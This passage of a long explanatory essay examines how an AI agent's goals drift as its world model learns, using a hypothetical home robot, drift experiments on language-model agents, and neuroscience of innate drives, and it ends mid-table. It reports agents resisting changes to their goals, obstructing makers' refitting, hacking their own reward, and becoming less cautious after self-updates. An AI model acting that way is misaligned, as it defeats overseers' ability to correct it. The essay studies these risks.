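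Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues more generally that an AI with a broad understanding of the world may well change its final goal, the one that its other goals serve. Part of his argument is that an agent understands its goal through its world model, so its understanding of the goal changes as the model does. He asks whether the objects made by a paper clip AI would still be paper clips once it had used up all the paper. He also imagines somebody asking us to pursue a goal that mentions phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, and asks whether we should follow what that person meant or what they would have meant had they known better. He thinks technical definitions have the same problem, because they depend on scientific theories that may also turn out to be wrong.

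Totschnig's other argument, which he considers the stronger one, is about validity. He argues that a general intelligence would know that a goal gets its authority from some value the goal serves, so it would drop a goal it could not justify. This works only if believing that a goal is unjustified changes what motivates the agent. The home robot could come to believe that nothing justifies its goal vector and still rank its plans by $w \cdot z$, because the ranking does not depend on that belief. The argument would apply to an agent that chooses its goals by reasoning about what is worth pursuing, but whether an agent does this depends on its design and not just its intelligence.

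### Whether an agent would protect its goal

Totschnig is arguing against a view that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have defended, that a rational agent will keep its final goal. The reasoning is short. An agent with utility function $U$ considers an action that would replace it with $U'$. It has to judge this action by $U$, and an agent that pursues $U'$ will usually achieve less of what $U$ favours:

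$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{switch to } U'] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U].$$

So the agent rejects the change. Tegmark at first finds this plausible, and asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ but made you want to kill your loved ones. He then questions whether the agent would reject the change.

*Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) identifies two assumptions behind the conclusion that an agent will protect its goal. The first is that the agent has a fixed, explicit representation of its goal. The second is that it chooses actions by predicting their results and scoring those results by its present goal. Many learners meet neither assumption. An agent may instead learn which actions have worked well in similar situations, in which case it has no stored goal to protect.

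Replying to Totschnig in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) points out that the agent must also foresee the change. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so even one that always maximises expected utility could take an action that unexpectedly alters its utility function. She also disagrees with Totschnig, doubting that an agent must be able to change its utility function to count as fully autonomous.

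The home robot also violates the assumption that the agent chooses whether to change its goal, since its planner does not select the nightly training. Even if the robot did guard its goal, on night 60 it would check $w$, find $(1, 0)$ exactly as the makers wrote it, and go to the stove, because the vector would no longer refer to what it did before.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* raises a different objection, that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to any goal it still has. This may be right about rationality, but a machine that ranks actions by the inequality above will reject the switch whether or not rationality requires it to. We can therefore expect a capable planner with a stored goal to resist changes to that goal that it foresees and can prevent, though its own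 learning may still change the goal.

### Four ways that goals change

Herd and colleagues sort changes in an agent's effective goals into four kinds. The last column of the table adds a case for the home robot.

| Kind of change | What happens | Example from Herd and colleagues | In the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation drift | The agent comes to value different things | A person learns to like mushrooms | The robot comes to value an occupied armchair |
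| Representation drift | The agent's concepts come to cover different things | Someone extends "pets" to include cows, and so protects them | "Resident" comes to cover a visiting daughter |
| Motivation hacking | The agent deliberately edits its own motivation | A person accepts an implant that produces constant ecstasy | The robot sets its reward to the maximum |
| Representation hacking | The agent deliberately makes its goals appear fulfilled | An agent that values rabbits simulates them instead of looking after real ones | The robot plays itself recordings of her sleeping |

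Herd and colleagues mainly argue that a remedy for one of these problems tends to make another worse. Hard-wiring the goal prevents motivation drift, because nothing else can acquire value by association with it. But it makes representation drift more dangerous, because the agent can't change its goal even as the meanings of the goal's terms change. People are partly protected because they can come to value new things by association. A Christian who loses her faith often still believes in helping the poor, and Herd and colleagues suggest that this is because helping has become rewarding in itself. Scoring every plan by its predicted results in the world should prevent motivation hacking in principle, but it takes a great deal of computation and doesn't prevent representation hacking.

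They report no experiments, but their analysis explains why the makers can't simply copy the human arrangement. A robot whose values spread by association would be more likely to end up valuing the armchair, although it would cope better with the loss of a concept.

### Measurements of drift

Researchers have started to measure how far agents depart from their goals, mostly with language models that operate software. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage a simulated share portfolio. Each had a stated goal, such as maximising profit, and received news and emails encouraging a conflicting one, such as cutting emissions. All four drifted to some degree, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments).

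*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted and whose record they could read. Several continued in the same direction. In the hardest version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 rounds on a temporary goal, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the main goal within ten rounds of taking over. Most of the others recognised the right goal and bought the right shares, but never sold the wrong ones.

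These models' weights did not change during the tests, so the drift came from the text in their context. Agents that store their own experience are more like the home robot. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let language-model agents collect records of harmless tasks, including chores in a simulated household, and then gave them harmful instructions. With the household records, GPT-4o carried out 29.0 per cent of these instructions, up from 21.2 without them, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 39.0 per cent, up from 30.1. Padding the instructions with other text of the same length had no consistent effect, so the increase came from the content of the records, which mostly showed the agent how to complete tasks and seldom when to refuse.

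Only part of this was a loss of caution. In 39 per cent of the household cases in which Claude turned from safe to unsafe, the records mainly corrected the format of its output. Its formatting errors had previously kept it from doing harm. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a larger effect in a coding agent, whose rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 45 per cent after it accumulated memories.

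*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools with paired agents that could not. One agent, for example, wrote itself a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Across all the candidate safety tests generated, the self-updating agents failed 32 per cent and their partners 24 per cent, a clear difference. The gap was wider on a set of 720 tests, where the self-updating agents failed 316 and their partners none. That result exaggerates the effect, because the test-generation procedure searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the updated one would fail.

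These experiments show that ordinary, useful learning can weaken a constraint that nobody meant to change. All of these agents had frozen weights, so the experiments did not test whether a goal attached to a learned state stays attached as the underlying network changes. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025) studied training that does change the weights, and found that different training algorithms left language models with different values even when the preference data were the same. This is at best indirect evidence about a robot that learns by acting.

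### Refitting the goal as the agent learns

The obvious remedy is to refit the link between goal and concept whenever the model changes. The makers keep their original recordings of the armchair and the stove, rated 0.9 and 0.2. On night 60 they run the recordings through the updated network, which now gives $(0.54, -0.73)$ and $(0.79, 0.23)$, and solve for the goal vector again. The new vector is about $(0.5, -0.87)$, and the robot goes back to the armchair.

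Refitting also handles the split on which de Blanc's formula failed. The ten recordings of the resident lying still now fall into two states, nine in "asleep" and one in "unconscious", which get values of 1 and 0 from the ratings. The makers can recover this distinction because they kept the individual ratings rather than only their average. They also need the raw recordings, because the new network cannot use the old internal codes.

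The reference meant to stay fixed is therefore a set of sensor recordings and people's judgements of them, and neither is completely fixed. De Blanc's method similarly depends on the agent's body, because it treats the possible sensor readings and motor commands as permanent. He leaves open what to do when somebody replaces a sensor. If the home robot gets a new camera, its old recordings may no longer resemble anything it sees.

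The judgements can go out of date too. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of language models that keep learning, describes the problem as conflict as well as forgetting, because new preferences may contradict older safety assumptions. Designers have to decide how far new data should override what the survey calls "historical alignment anchors". For example, a resident who welcomed help with bathing in the spring may refuse it in the autumn. Somebody has to decide whether her refusal replaces the old ratings or is a symptom the robot should report.

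Old recordings also give no information about situations they don't contain. The robot could ask a person about these, but Herd and colleagues warn that it must also interpret an instruction such as "check with me before you do anything I might not like", and the meaning of that instruction can drift too. A planner that protects its present goal also has a reason to stop the makers from refitting that goal, and Menon and colleagues note that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct.

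The makers could avoid all this by freezing the part of the network that the goal refers to, as V-JEPA 2 does with its encoder. The goal would then keep its meaning, but that part of the robot's model could never learn to tell sleep from unconsciousness. Animals keep learning without a file of rated recordings to check against. A set of innate circuits stays comparatively fixed in them and keeps supplying a signal whatever the rest of the brain has learned.

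## How evolution steers animals that learn

A genome has to motivate a brain that hasn't formed its concepts yet, and the home robot's makers face the same problem. A gosling must stay close to its mother, but no gene describes what she looks like. A child comes to care what particular people think of her, although she had all her genes years before she met them. Goslings and children nearly always acquire these aims, so genomes must have some way to bring them about.

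### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome can hold at most 6.2 billion bits. The brain has some 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Even if a single bit could describe a synapse, the wiring would need

$$\frac{10^{14}}{6.2 \times 10^{9}} \approx 16{,}000$$

times as much information as the genome can hold. One bit is a low estimate, since it takes about 33 bits to pick out one neuron among 10 billion. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the human cortex alone would need at least $10^{15}$ bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome contains. They call this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. Its genome could hold about 200 million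 bits, and a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons takes only about 90,000.

*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) concludes from similar figures that heredity cannot fully pre-wire a human nervous system. This is clearly right, but the arithmetic does not show that the brain starts blank, because a short rule can specify a large network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. The arithmetic also does not show that innate drives must be crude for lack of space. By the same count, the human genome could hold the worm's whole wiring table 68,000 times. Only a small part of the genome affects how the brain is wired, but a circuit that detects snake-like shapes would not need much space.

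Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much skill can pass through such a bottleneck. They trained one artificial network, which stood for the brain, to recognise handwritten digits. A much smaller network, which stood for the genome, generated its connections. The small network took the labels of any two neurons as input and gave the strength of the connection between them as output. The aim was to find a genome $G$ that minimises

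$$J = E_0(G) + \gamma H(G),$$

where $E_0$ is the error rate of the large network before it has any training of its own, $H$ is the size of the genome, and $\gamma$ sets how much size counts. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error. With about 2,000 numbers in the genome and 600,000 in the brain, the large network classified 94 per cent of digits correctly "at birth", compared with 10 per cent by chance and about 98 per cent after ordinary training. On colour photographs of things such as cats and aeroplanes, a genome 92 times smaller than the brain gave 76 per cent at birth, against 89 per cent for a fully trained network.

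The inherited skill was fairly specific. A network that started with connections from the digit genome learned to classify pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections. The photograph genome sped up learning to read house numbers when it supplied only the network's first layers, but slowed that learning when it supplied the last ones. Later, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that networks generated from a compressed code performed as well as directly trained ones on both of its tasks.

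In these experiments, the large network learned first, and the small one then learned to reproduce the resulting connections. Biology differs because an animal's genome has no access to what the animal's brain has learned. Shuvaev and colleagues say that they used this procedure because it was efficient, and did not intend it as a detailed model of evolution. Their results show that a short genome can encode a useful skill, but not how a genome could attach a drive to a concept that the animal will form later.

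### Innate and learned behaviour

Researchers usually find out what a genome contributes by removing the experience that might have taught the animal the same thing. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes several such experiments. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows whose tunnels differ greatly in length and complexity. Young raised by foster mothers of another species still dug like their biological parents, so they can't have learned the design from the mice that raised them.

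In another experiment, monkeys raised without seeing any faces preferred faces the first time they saw them, but a monkey still has to learn which face belongs to which individual. Similarly, young rats have brain cells that respond to particular places from the first time they explore outside the nest, but which place each cell responds to depends on the rat's surroundings.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that clever learning explains less than AI researchers tend to assume. He compares two species that are equally capable as adults. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive that month. Learning is worth the delay when the surroundings vary too much for fixed behaviour to work. For example, a fruit-eating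 animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

These experiments show that animals inherit preferences and skills as well as the ability to learn. A preference for face-like patterns could depend on a simple test of visual input, but caring about one particular animal, or about being respected, requires concepts that come only from experience.

### Why a genome cannot address a learned concept

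Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, explains the obstacle in *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI. Mice run from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn a pattern for such shapes. But nothing determines in advance which neurons will store it, so the genome can't contain instructions to connect those neurons to the circuit for running away. The detector that triggers the escape has to be in a part of the brain that the genome does wire up, and mice appear to have one in the brainstem.

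Some AI alignment researchers have drawn a much more general conclusion from the same obstacle. They argue that a genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when and only when a person is thinking about death, because the concept of death forms late and in no predictable set of neurons. The same would be true of thoughts about cheating on a partner or about money already wasted on a project. Sense organs are different. The cells of the retina are in the same place in everybody, so a genome could specify a circuit that takes their signals and responds to babyish faces. This argument from inaccessibility has the same form as the argument about reference, with the genome in place of the designer.

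The argument leaves three possibilities. Evolution may have found a general method for locating learned concepts, which robot designers could copy. It may have found a method that depends on something designers lack, such as an enormous number of trials. Or genomes may not refer directly to most learned concepts, in which case human values grow out of simpler signals combined with learning. The argument's proponents favour the third. At different times, the person who developed it estimated a 3 to 8 per cent chance that the genome has direct access to several such concepts.

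Concepts probably don't settle in consistent enough regions across brains for a genome to connect drives to them by location, at least in the most important cases. People who are blind from birth develop a substantially different layout of brain functions, so a circuit wired to the region where sighted people represent the concept of a person would connect to the wrong place. People born blind still care about others, so a fixed location can't be what makes people care about each other.

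Two other replies are more successful. One is that a genome can specify a concept through examples. A simple innate circuit can pick out roughly the right cases at some stage of development and train a learned circuit on them, much as the makers used ratings to teach agents A, B and C. If brains do this, then the first of the three possibilities is partly true, and the argument rules out only a direct connection.

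The other reply is that a genome can use more than raw signals from the eyes and ears. Organisms regulated their temperature, energy and growth long before any had a brain that learned, and the genome already encoded circuits for doing so. A learning brain could take its goals from these circuits through the body's internal sensations. To give an animal the goal of eating, the genome can make hunger unpleasant and leave the animal to learn what relieves it, without having to locate the concept of food. This explains hunger well, and perhaps sex, but it's less obvious how it would produce love for one's family.

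### The evidence from heritability

A different objection, from evolutionary psychology, is that the results of twin studies are hard to explain if genes provide only a few crude rewards at birth and experience does everything else. A 2015 meta-analysis of 2,748 papers, covering 17,804 human traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49. Researchers have found that food preferences, moral attitudes and religiosity are heritable to some degree, and that political values are about 40 per cent heritable. The heritability of some traits increases with age, with that of intelligence rising from about 20 per cent in infancy to 80 per cent in adulthood.

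Another part of the objection is that a genome never has to search an adult brain for anything. Genetic variants build slightly different brains, and the variants that lead to more offspring spread. We can't trace every step by which genes build a hand or an immune system either, so our failure to imagine how they could produce a fear of death doesn't prove that they can't.

How much this shows depends on what heritability measures. It is a ratio of variances,

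$$h^2 = \frac{V_G}{V_P},$$

where $V_P$ is how much a trait varies in a population and $V_G$ is the part of that variation due to genetic differences. Suppose half the people in a village carry a gene variant that makes being scolded more unpleasant. As adults, the carriers score 60 on average for respect for rules and the others score 40, so the variance due to the gene is $10^2 = 100$. If differences in experience add another 100, the heritability of respect for rules is 0.5. The gene affects only how unpleasant scolding is, and each person has had to learn what a rule is.

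A rise in heritability with age also fits this kind of explanation. People with similar innate rewards may end up with similar opinions, but only after they have met enough people and ideas to find the ones that appeal to them. Innate rewards can also change as the body matures, as the sex drive does at puberty. The twin studies are good evidence against the view that genes have little influence on adult values. They do not show that a genome can refer directly to a learned concept, because they measure the size of genes' influence and not the mechanism behind it.

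The comparison with hands is also weaker than it looks, because the instructions for growing a hand can rely on chemical signals that mark where on the body it belongs, whereas where a concept ends up in the brain depends partly on the person's experience. Selection can also help an animal avoid death without giving it a concept of death. Jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators approaching from behind, which protect the spider without any circuit that represents death. Proponents of the inaccessibility argument can accept that evolution has produced many such devices.

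### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes offers a detailed account of how innate signals could reach learned concepts. He divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain and includes the cortex, the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. He thinks it learns from scratch, meaning its outputs are useless at first and improve through experience. The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the genome specifies what it does. The steering subsystem supplies the rewards, so a squirrel's brain learns to do what is good for a squirrel.

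The two subsystems interact in four steps:

1. Signals from the senses go to both. While the visual cortex learns patterns in what the animal sees, the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, runs fixed tests for a few shapes and movements.
2. When one of these tests gives a positive result, the steering subsystem starts an innate reaction. For example, a scuttling shape makes the body tense.
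3. A predictor, usually in the striatum or amygdala, receives the concepts that are active in the cortex at that moment and learns to predict the reaction.
4. The predictor's output returns to the steering subsystem, where it can set off the reaction by itself.

A simple learning rule for the third step is

$$\hat y = w \cdot z, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - \hat y)\,z,$$

where $z$ lists the active concepts, $y$ is 1 when the innate detector fires, $\hat y$ is the prediction and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose that in one person's brain the first number stands for spiders and the second for supper. Each time she sees a spider, $z = (1, 0)$ and $y = 1$. If $w$ starts at $(0, 0)$ and $\eta$ is 0.5, then after three spiders $w$ is $(0.875, 0)$. When a friend warns her that there is a spider behind her, the detector has nothing to respond to, but the concept is active and the predictor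 gives 0.875, so she tenses anyway. In someone whose brain stores the two concepts in the opposite order, the same three spiders produce $(0, 0.875)$. The genome has to specify the detector, the predictor and the output line, but not where the concept will be.

The predictor can also learn from the wrong concept. If she was thinking about supper when the first spider appeared, the rule would attach the reaction to supper. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem prevents this by forcing her attention onto what she sees, and by letting the predictor learn only while her attention is there. This would also help explain why some fears are easier to learn than others. On one account, people inherit a tendency to notice snake-like shapes rather than a fear of snakes, and fear then becomes attached to what they notice.

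The home robot's makers could copy this part of the design by installing a fixed circuit that recognises screams and letting it train a predictor on the robot's learned states. The robot would then learn to respond to whatever usually accompanies screams, such as the sight of the resident on the floor. If its world model later changed, new screams would retrain the predictor, so the predictor would not go wrong as Agent A's fixed goal vector did. But the robot would also learn from screams on television. The predictor would learn nothing if the resident never screamed, and it could become outdated if she stopped.

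Parts of this account are well supported. Vision reaches both the cortex and the superior colliculus, mice defend themselves against looming shapes without learning to, and a group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger and other changes. The claim that nine tenths of the brain learns from scratch is more controversial. Twin studies find genetic influence on the structure of the entire cortex. Byrnes can accept this, because he counts a region as learning from scratch if it has to learn the details, even if its large-scale wiring is innate, just as an untrained artificial network has a designed architecture. But the more that innate wiring determines which patterns a region will learn, the easier it would be for a genome to encode in advance where to find them, and nobody knows how much the wiring determines.

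Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay by a researcher who proposed a similar idea in 2016, also gives innate training signals the role Byrnes describes. It suggests that evolution built many specific signals to train different parts of the cortex. It argues that AI research has largely worked out architectures and learning rules but has explored much less which signals should drive the learning.

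### How a gosling finds its mother

Filial imprinting is a good test for any such account, because the gosling's goal concerns a particular individual. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it. The object is almost always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have become attached to other animals, and even to boots and boxes.

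In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), another chapter of the series, Byrnes describes how a brain could do this. The steering subsystem contains a crude detector for objects that might be a mother. A dedicated predictor receives the gosling's learned visual concepts. Whenever the detector fires during the critical period, it trains the predictor to give a high output for whatever the gosling is looking at. The predictor stops learning when the period ends, and from then on it responds to the goose it was trained on and not to others. The steering subsystem rewards the gosling for staying near whatever makes the predictor respond.

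In this account, the genome contains a rough test, a period in which to apply it, and a connection from the predictor's output to the reward. It contains no description of the mother, but the test usually picks her out because a newly hatched gosling is normally next to her. When the gosling is near the boots instead, the predictor attaches its drive to a boot just as firmly, and later experience of geese doesn't correct it.

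Freezing the predictor also brings back the problem caused by the home robot's nightly training. If the gosling's visual concepts keep changing, the predictor will gradually stop responding to the right goose. A gosling may not need the predictor for long enough for this to matter, and an older goose could rely on another mechanism, such as a preference for familiar companions. The makers of a robot that had to work for ten years could not count on this. The spider predictor avoids the problem because its detector keeps training it, but a mother detector that kept working would train the gosling to follow any passing goose.

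Imprinting is a well-established behaviour, but the circuit is conjecture. Byrnes says he finds it plausible but hasn't read the literature on imprinting deeply. For specifying goals, a workable circuit would be enough, because it would show that a drive can come to refer to an individual that nobody described beforehand.

A second sketch in the same chapter deals with young children's fear of strangers. No sensory test could detect a stranger, because whether someone is a stranger depends on whom the child has met. Byrnes suggests an innate rule that any adult triggers fear unless the child's predictors indicate that the child is safe and comfortable. If a stranger stays for an hour, plays with the child and does no harm, the fear fades and the predictors learn to predict comfort around that person. For most children, the rule picks out strangers without referring to them.

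### Social instincts

Explaining how someone's remark can hurt is harder, because the insult exists only in the listener's understanding of language and of the speaker, and no simple test of sights or sounds will detect it. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, revised May 2026) tries to explain it by combining the visual tests in the superior colliculus, the predictors in the amygdala and the brainstem's control over attention and learning.

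An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the mechanism in detail. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and ways of walking, and together they switch on a signal for the presence of another person. A predictor learns to switch on the same signal when a person is only thinking of someone else. The signal makes the brain ignore its own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. During that time, the concepts a person normally uses for her own feelings settle on whatever best fits the other person. She has already learned from her own experience to connect the concept of pain with the bodily state of pain, so the same connection now signals to the steering subsystem that somebody else seems to be in pain.

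This would solve the grounding problem for feelings, because the steering subsystem has innate states for pain, pleasure and arousal. It wouldn't work for what another person sees or thinks, because the steering subsystem has no innate state for, say, the saxophone a friend is looking at.

Byrnes then proposes a circuit for both compassion and spite. In simplified form, the reward a person gets from someone else's apparent feeling is

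$$v = a\, f\, p,$$

where $p$ is how pleased the other person seems, $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ measures how important the encounter feels. If a friend burns her hand, then with $p = -0.8$, $f = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, the reward is $-0.4$. The sight is unpleasant and gives a motive to help. If an enemy burns his hand, $f = -1$ and the reward is $+0.4$. On this account, kindness and cruelty come from the same mechanism, and other circuits decide who counts as a friend.

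The circuit could also produce the wish to be liked. It is most active at moments such as eye contact, when each person is usually thinking about the other. If one of them feels pleasure at such a moment, it is mostly pleasure in the other's company, so people come to find it rewarding when others enjoy their company. An insult would hurt for the same reason, since it usually shows that the speaker thinks badly of the listener. Byrnes develops this account of sympathy in *Social drives 1* (2025), where he estimates that there are dozens of innate drives.

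Some evidence comes from rats. In one experiment, they chose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helped another rat. In another, they freed trapped rats, but only those they were on friendly terms with. This resembles a reward that depends on $f$. However, Byrnes points out that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding, which would require only an innate detector for that sound. He says he is certain of the innate detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about the particular social circuits. He can only guess where in the brain to look for most of the signals. His account shows that a genome could in principle give a learning animal social goals without locating the animal's social concepts, but nobody has yet shown that human brains work this way.

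### Stand-ins for natural selection

Innate detectors and rewards are useful only if they favour things that helped the animal's ancestors to survive and reproduce. Heylighen explains this with an idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors", meaning that they stand in for natural selection. For example, natural selection eliminates animals that eat poisonous berries, but an animal that finds bitter berries disgusting spits them out before they can poison it.

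Campbell thought of these mechanisms as a hierarchy, in which later and more abstract selectors anticipate what older ones would select or reject. For example, pain makes an animal draw back from something that is damaging it. An animal that can see a thorn bush and imagine walking into it can avoid both the damage and the pain. Heylighen traces the hierarchy back to the first cells, whose membranes let in useful molecules and kept out harmful ones. In Byrnes's model, the innate reactions would be the older selectors, and the predictors would let an animal respond before anything triggers those reactions.

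Evolution can shape an animal's goals without a designer who knows what those goals refer to, because selection acts on the results of behaviour. If a circuit makes animals avoid poison, the genes for it spread, whether or not anything in the brain represents poison or survival. A robot's makers have to work out whether a state in the robot's model stands for harm. Selection works without this step because animals that come to harm leave fewer descendants.

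A vicarious selector is still a proxy, and it makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 berries in a forest are poisonous, and 18 of the poisonous berries and 10 of the harmless ones are bitter. For every 100 berries it tries, an animal that spits out the bitter ones rejects 10 harmless berries and eats 2 poisonous ones. Its descendants may inherit a second selector that prevents some of the remaining mistakes, such as a lasting aversion to any food that came before an illness. Heylighen argues that evolution has refined its proxies by adding such checks, and that selection removes animals whose selectors go wrong systematically.

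Evolution corrects only mistakes that recur over many generations and affect how many offspring the animals leave. If a new plant with sweet, poisonous berries spreads into the forest, animals that can't learn to avoid it within their lifetimes will keep eating the berries until enough have died for a different taste preference to become common. Evolution hasn't corrected the home robot's detectors, so its makers would need another way to find out which ones mislead it.

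## Evolving the rewards of artificial agents

The home robot's makers can't wait for natural selection to correct its detectors, but they can simulate many generations on a computer. Researchers have evolved goals this way since the early 1990s. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, points out that organisms in nature have no predefined reward function, so evolution must have produced their preferences. In the simulations closest to nature, nobody defines the agents' goals either.

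### The two loops

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the method as two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, an agent learns during its life to increase a reward

$$R(s) = w \cdot f(s) = \sum_i w_i f_i(s),$$

where the $f_i(s)$ are signals from its sensors and the $w_i$ are weights it inherited. One signal might be 1 whenever the agent is eating and 0 otherwise. A positive weight on a signal leads the agent to seek it, and a negative weight leads the agent to avoid it.

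The outer loop changes the weights:

1. Each agent in a population starts life with its own weights, which stay fixed.
2. It learns how to act from the rewards that those weights produce.
3. It leaves some number of offspring, or dies without any.
4. Each offspring gets a copy of its parent's weights with small random changes, and does its own learning.

The weights must apply to sensor signals, not to learned concepts. Otherwise the offspring of agent A could inherit A's weights, learn agent B's code and be rewarded for being near a hot pan. Selection could not build on weights whose meaning changed at every birth. A sensor signal means the same thing in parent and offspring because they have the same kind of body.

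### Selection acts on offspring

An invented example shows how the outer loop works. Agents with weights A ignore predators. Half of them survive to breed, and each survivor has 4 offspring. Weights B punish the sight of a predator, so agents with these weights spend time fleeing when they could be feeding. Nine tenths of them survive, but each survivor has only 3 offspring. The expected numbers are

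$$0.5 \times 4 = 2.0 \quad \text{for A}, \qquad 0.9 \times 3 = 2.7 \quad \text{for B}.$$

From equal numbers, B outnumbers A after five generations by $(2.7/2.0)^5$, or about 4.5 to 1.

This calculation doesn't use the reward $R$. Suppose both kinds of agent get 1 point for each berry they eat, and B also loses 1 point each time it sees a predator. An A agent that survives eats 40 berries and earns 40 points. A B agent that survives eats 30, sees 10 predators and earns 20. B spreads even though its survivors earn half as much, because selection acts only on the number of offspring.

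The result also depends on the predators. If they hunted less well and 70 per cent of A agents survived, A agents would average 2.8 offspring. B agents would still average 2.7, so fear would slowly disappear from the population, even though being eaten would be just as bad for the agent.

### Inherited goals that fade

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with only natural selection as feedback. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the model in detail. Agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each had two neural networks. The evaluation network, which it inherited and could not change, gave a number $E(s)$ for how good its situation was. The action network chose its moves and learned from the change in that number,

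$$r_t = E(s_t) - E(s_{t-1}).$$

Agents that collected enough energy could reproduce. Ackley and Littman supplied no score of their own for how well an agent had done.

Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest on average before dying out. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, while those that only evolved died out much sooner. Evolution helped on this measure, but much less than learning did.

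More important for anyone hoping to evolve a goal, selection in the successful populations preserved the goal only while it helped agents learn. In early generations, the genes for judging food to be good stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied. Later it was the other way round. By then the agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so they no longer needed to value it to learn that behaviour. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed this effect or measured its strength.

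Ackley and Littman interpreted the change as a case of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps evolution to make innate what animals first had to learn. Mitchell and Forrest explain the effect with a simpler model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. A network has 20 connections, and only one of the roughly one million ways to set them works. Genes fix some connections and leave others open, and the network gets 1,000 random guesses at the open ones. If 10 connections are fixed correctly and 10 are open, the network has 1,024 combinations to try and about a 62 per cent chance of success. The same genes would give no advantage without learning, and evolution never found the solution when the experiment was run that way. When networks could learn, those that started closer to the answer found it sooner and left more copies, until some were born with every connection right.

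Evolution can also make use of signals from inside the body. Burtsev, Red'ko and Gusarev, in *Alife Model of Evolutionary Emergence of Purposeful Adaptive Behavior*, simulated agents in a row of 900 cells where grass grew at random. The agents did not learn, but evolution adjusted the 63 connections that controlled their behaviour. Some populations had two internal signals,

$$M_E = \max\left\{\frac{R_0 - R}{R_0},\, 0\right\}, \qquad M_R = \min\left\{\frac{R}{R_1},\, 1\right\},$$

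where $R$ is here the agent's store of energy and not its reward. The hunger signal $M_E$ rises as the store falls below $R_0$. The mating signal $M_R$ rises with the store until it reaches $R_1$, which was half of $R_0$. An agent with a quarter of $R_0$ therefore had a hunger signal of 0.75 and a mating signal of 0.5.

At first, neither signal influenced behaviour. Evolution connected them so that agents short of energy looked for food instead of trying to mate. Populations with and without the signals died out when grass was very scarce and survived when it was plentiful. At an intermediate supply, only populations with the signals survived. Burtsev and his colleagues designed the signals, so the experiment shows that evolution can connect an existing drive to useful behaviour, but not that it can create a new one.

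### When rewarding success makes an agent fail

If selection favours agents that eat, the obvious reward is one for eating. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, set out a framework for asking whether that is the best choice, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. They keep reward separate from fitness, a score $F$ for the agent's whole life $h$. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest average fitness to an agent that learns from it:

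$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r), E\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

Here $A(r)$ is the agent learning with reward $r$, and $P$ is the range of environments $E$ it might be born into.

In one experiment, the agent moved on a grid of nine squares arranged as three corridors. A worm was at the end of one corridor, and the agent could not see it from any other square. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent learned a world model and planned with it, but the model did not account for where the agent had just been, so it kept predicting worms where the agent had found them before.

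Singh and colleagues tried rewards that combined eating with novelty. The novelty part was $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
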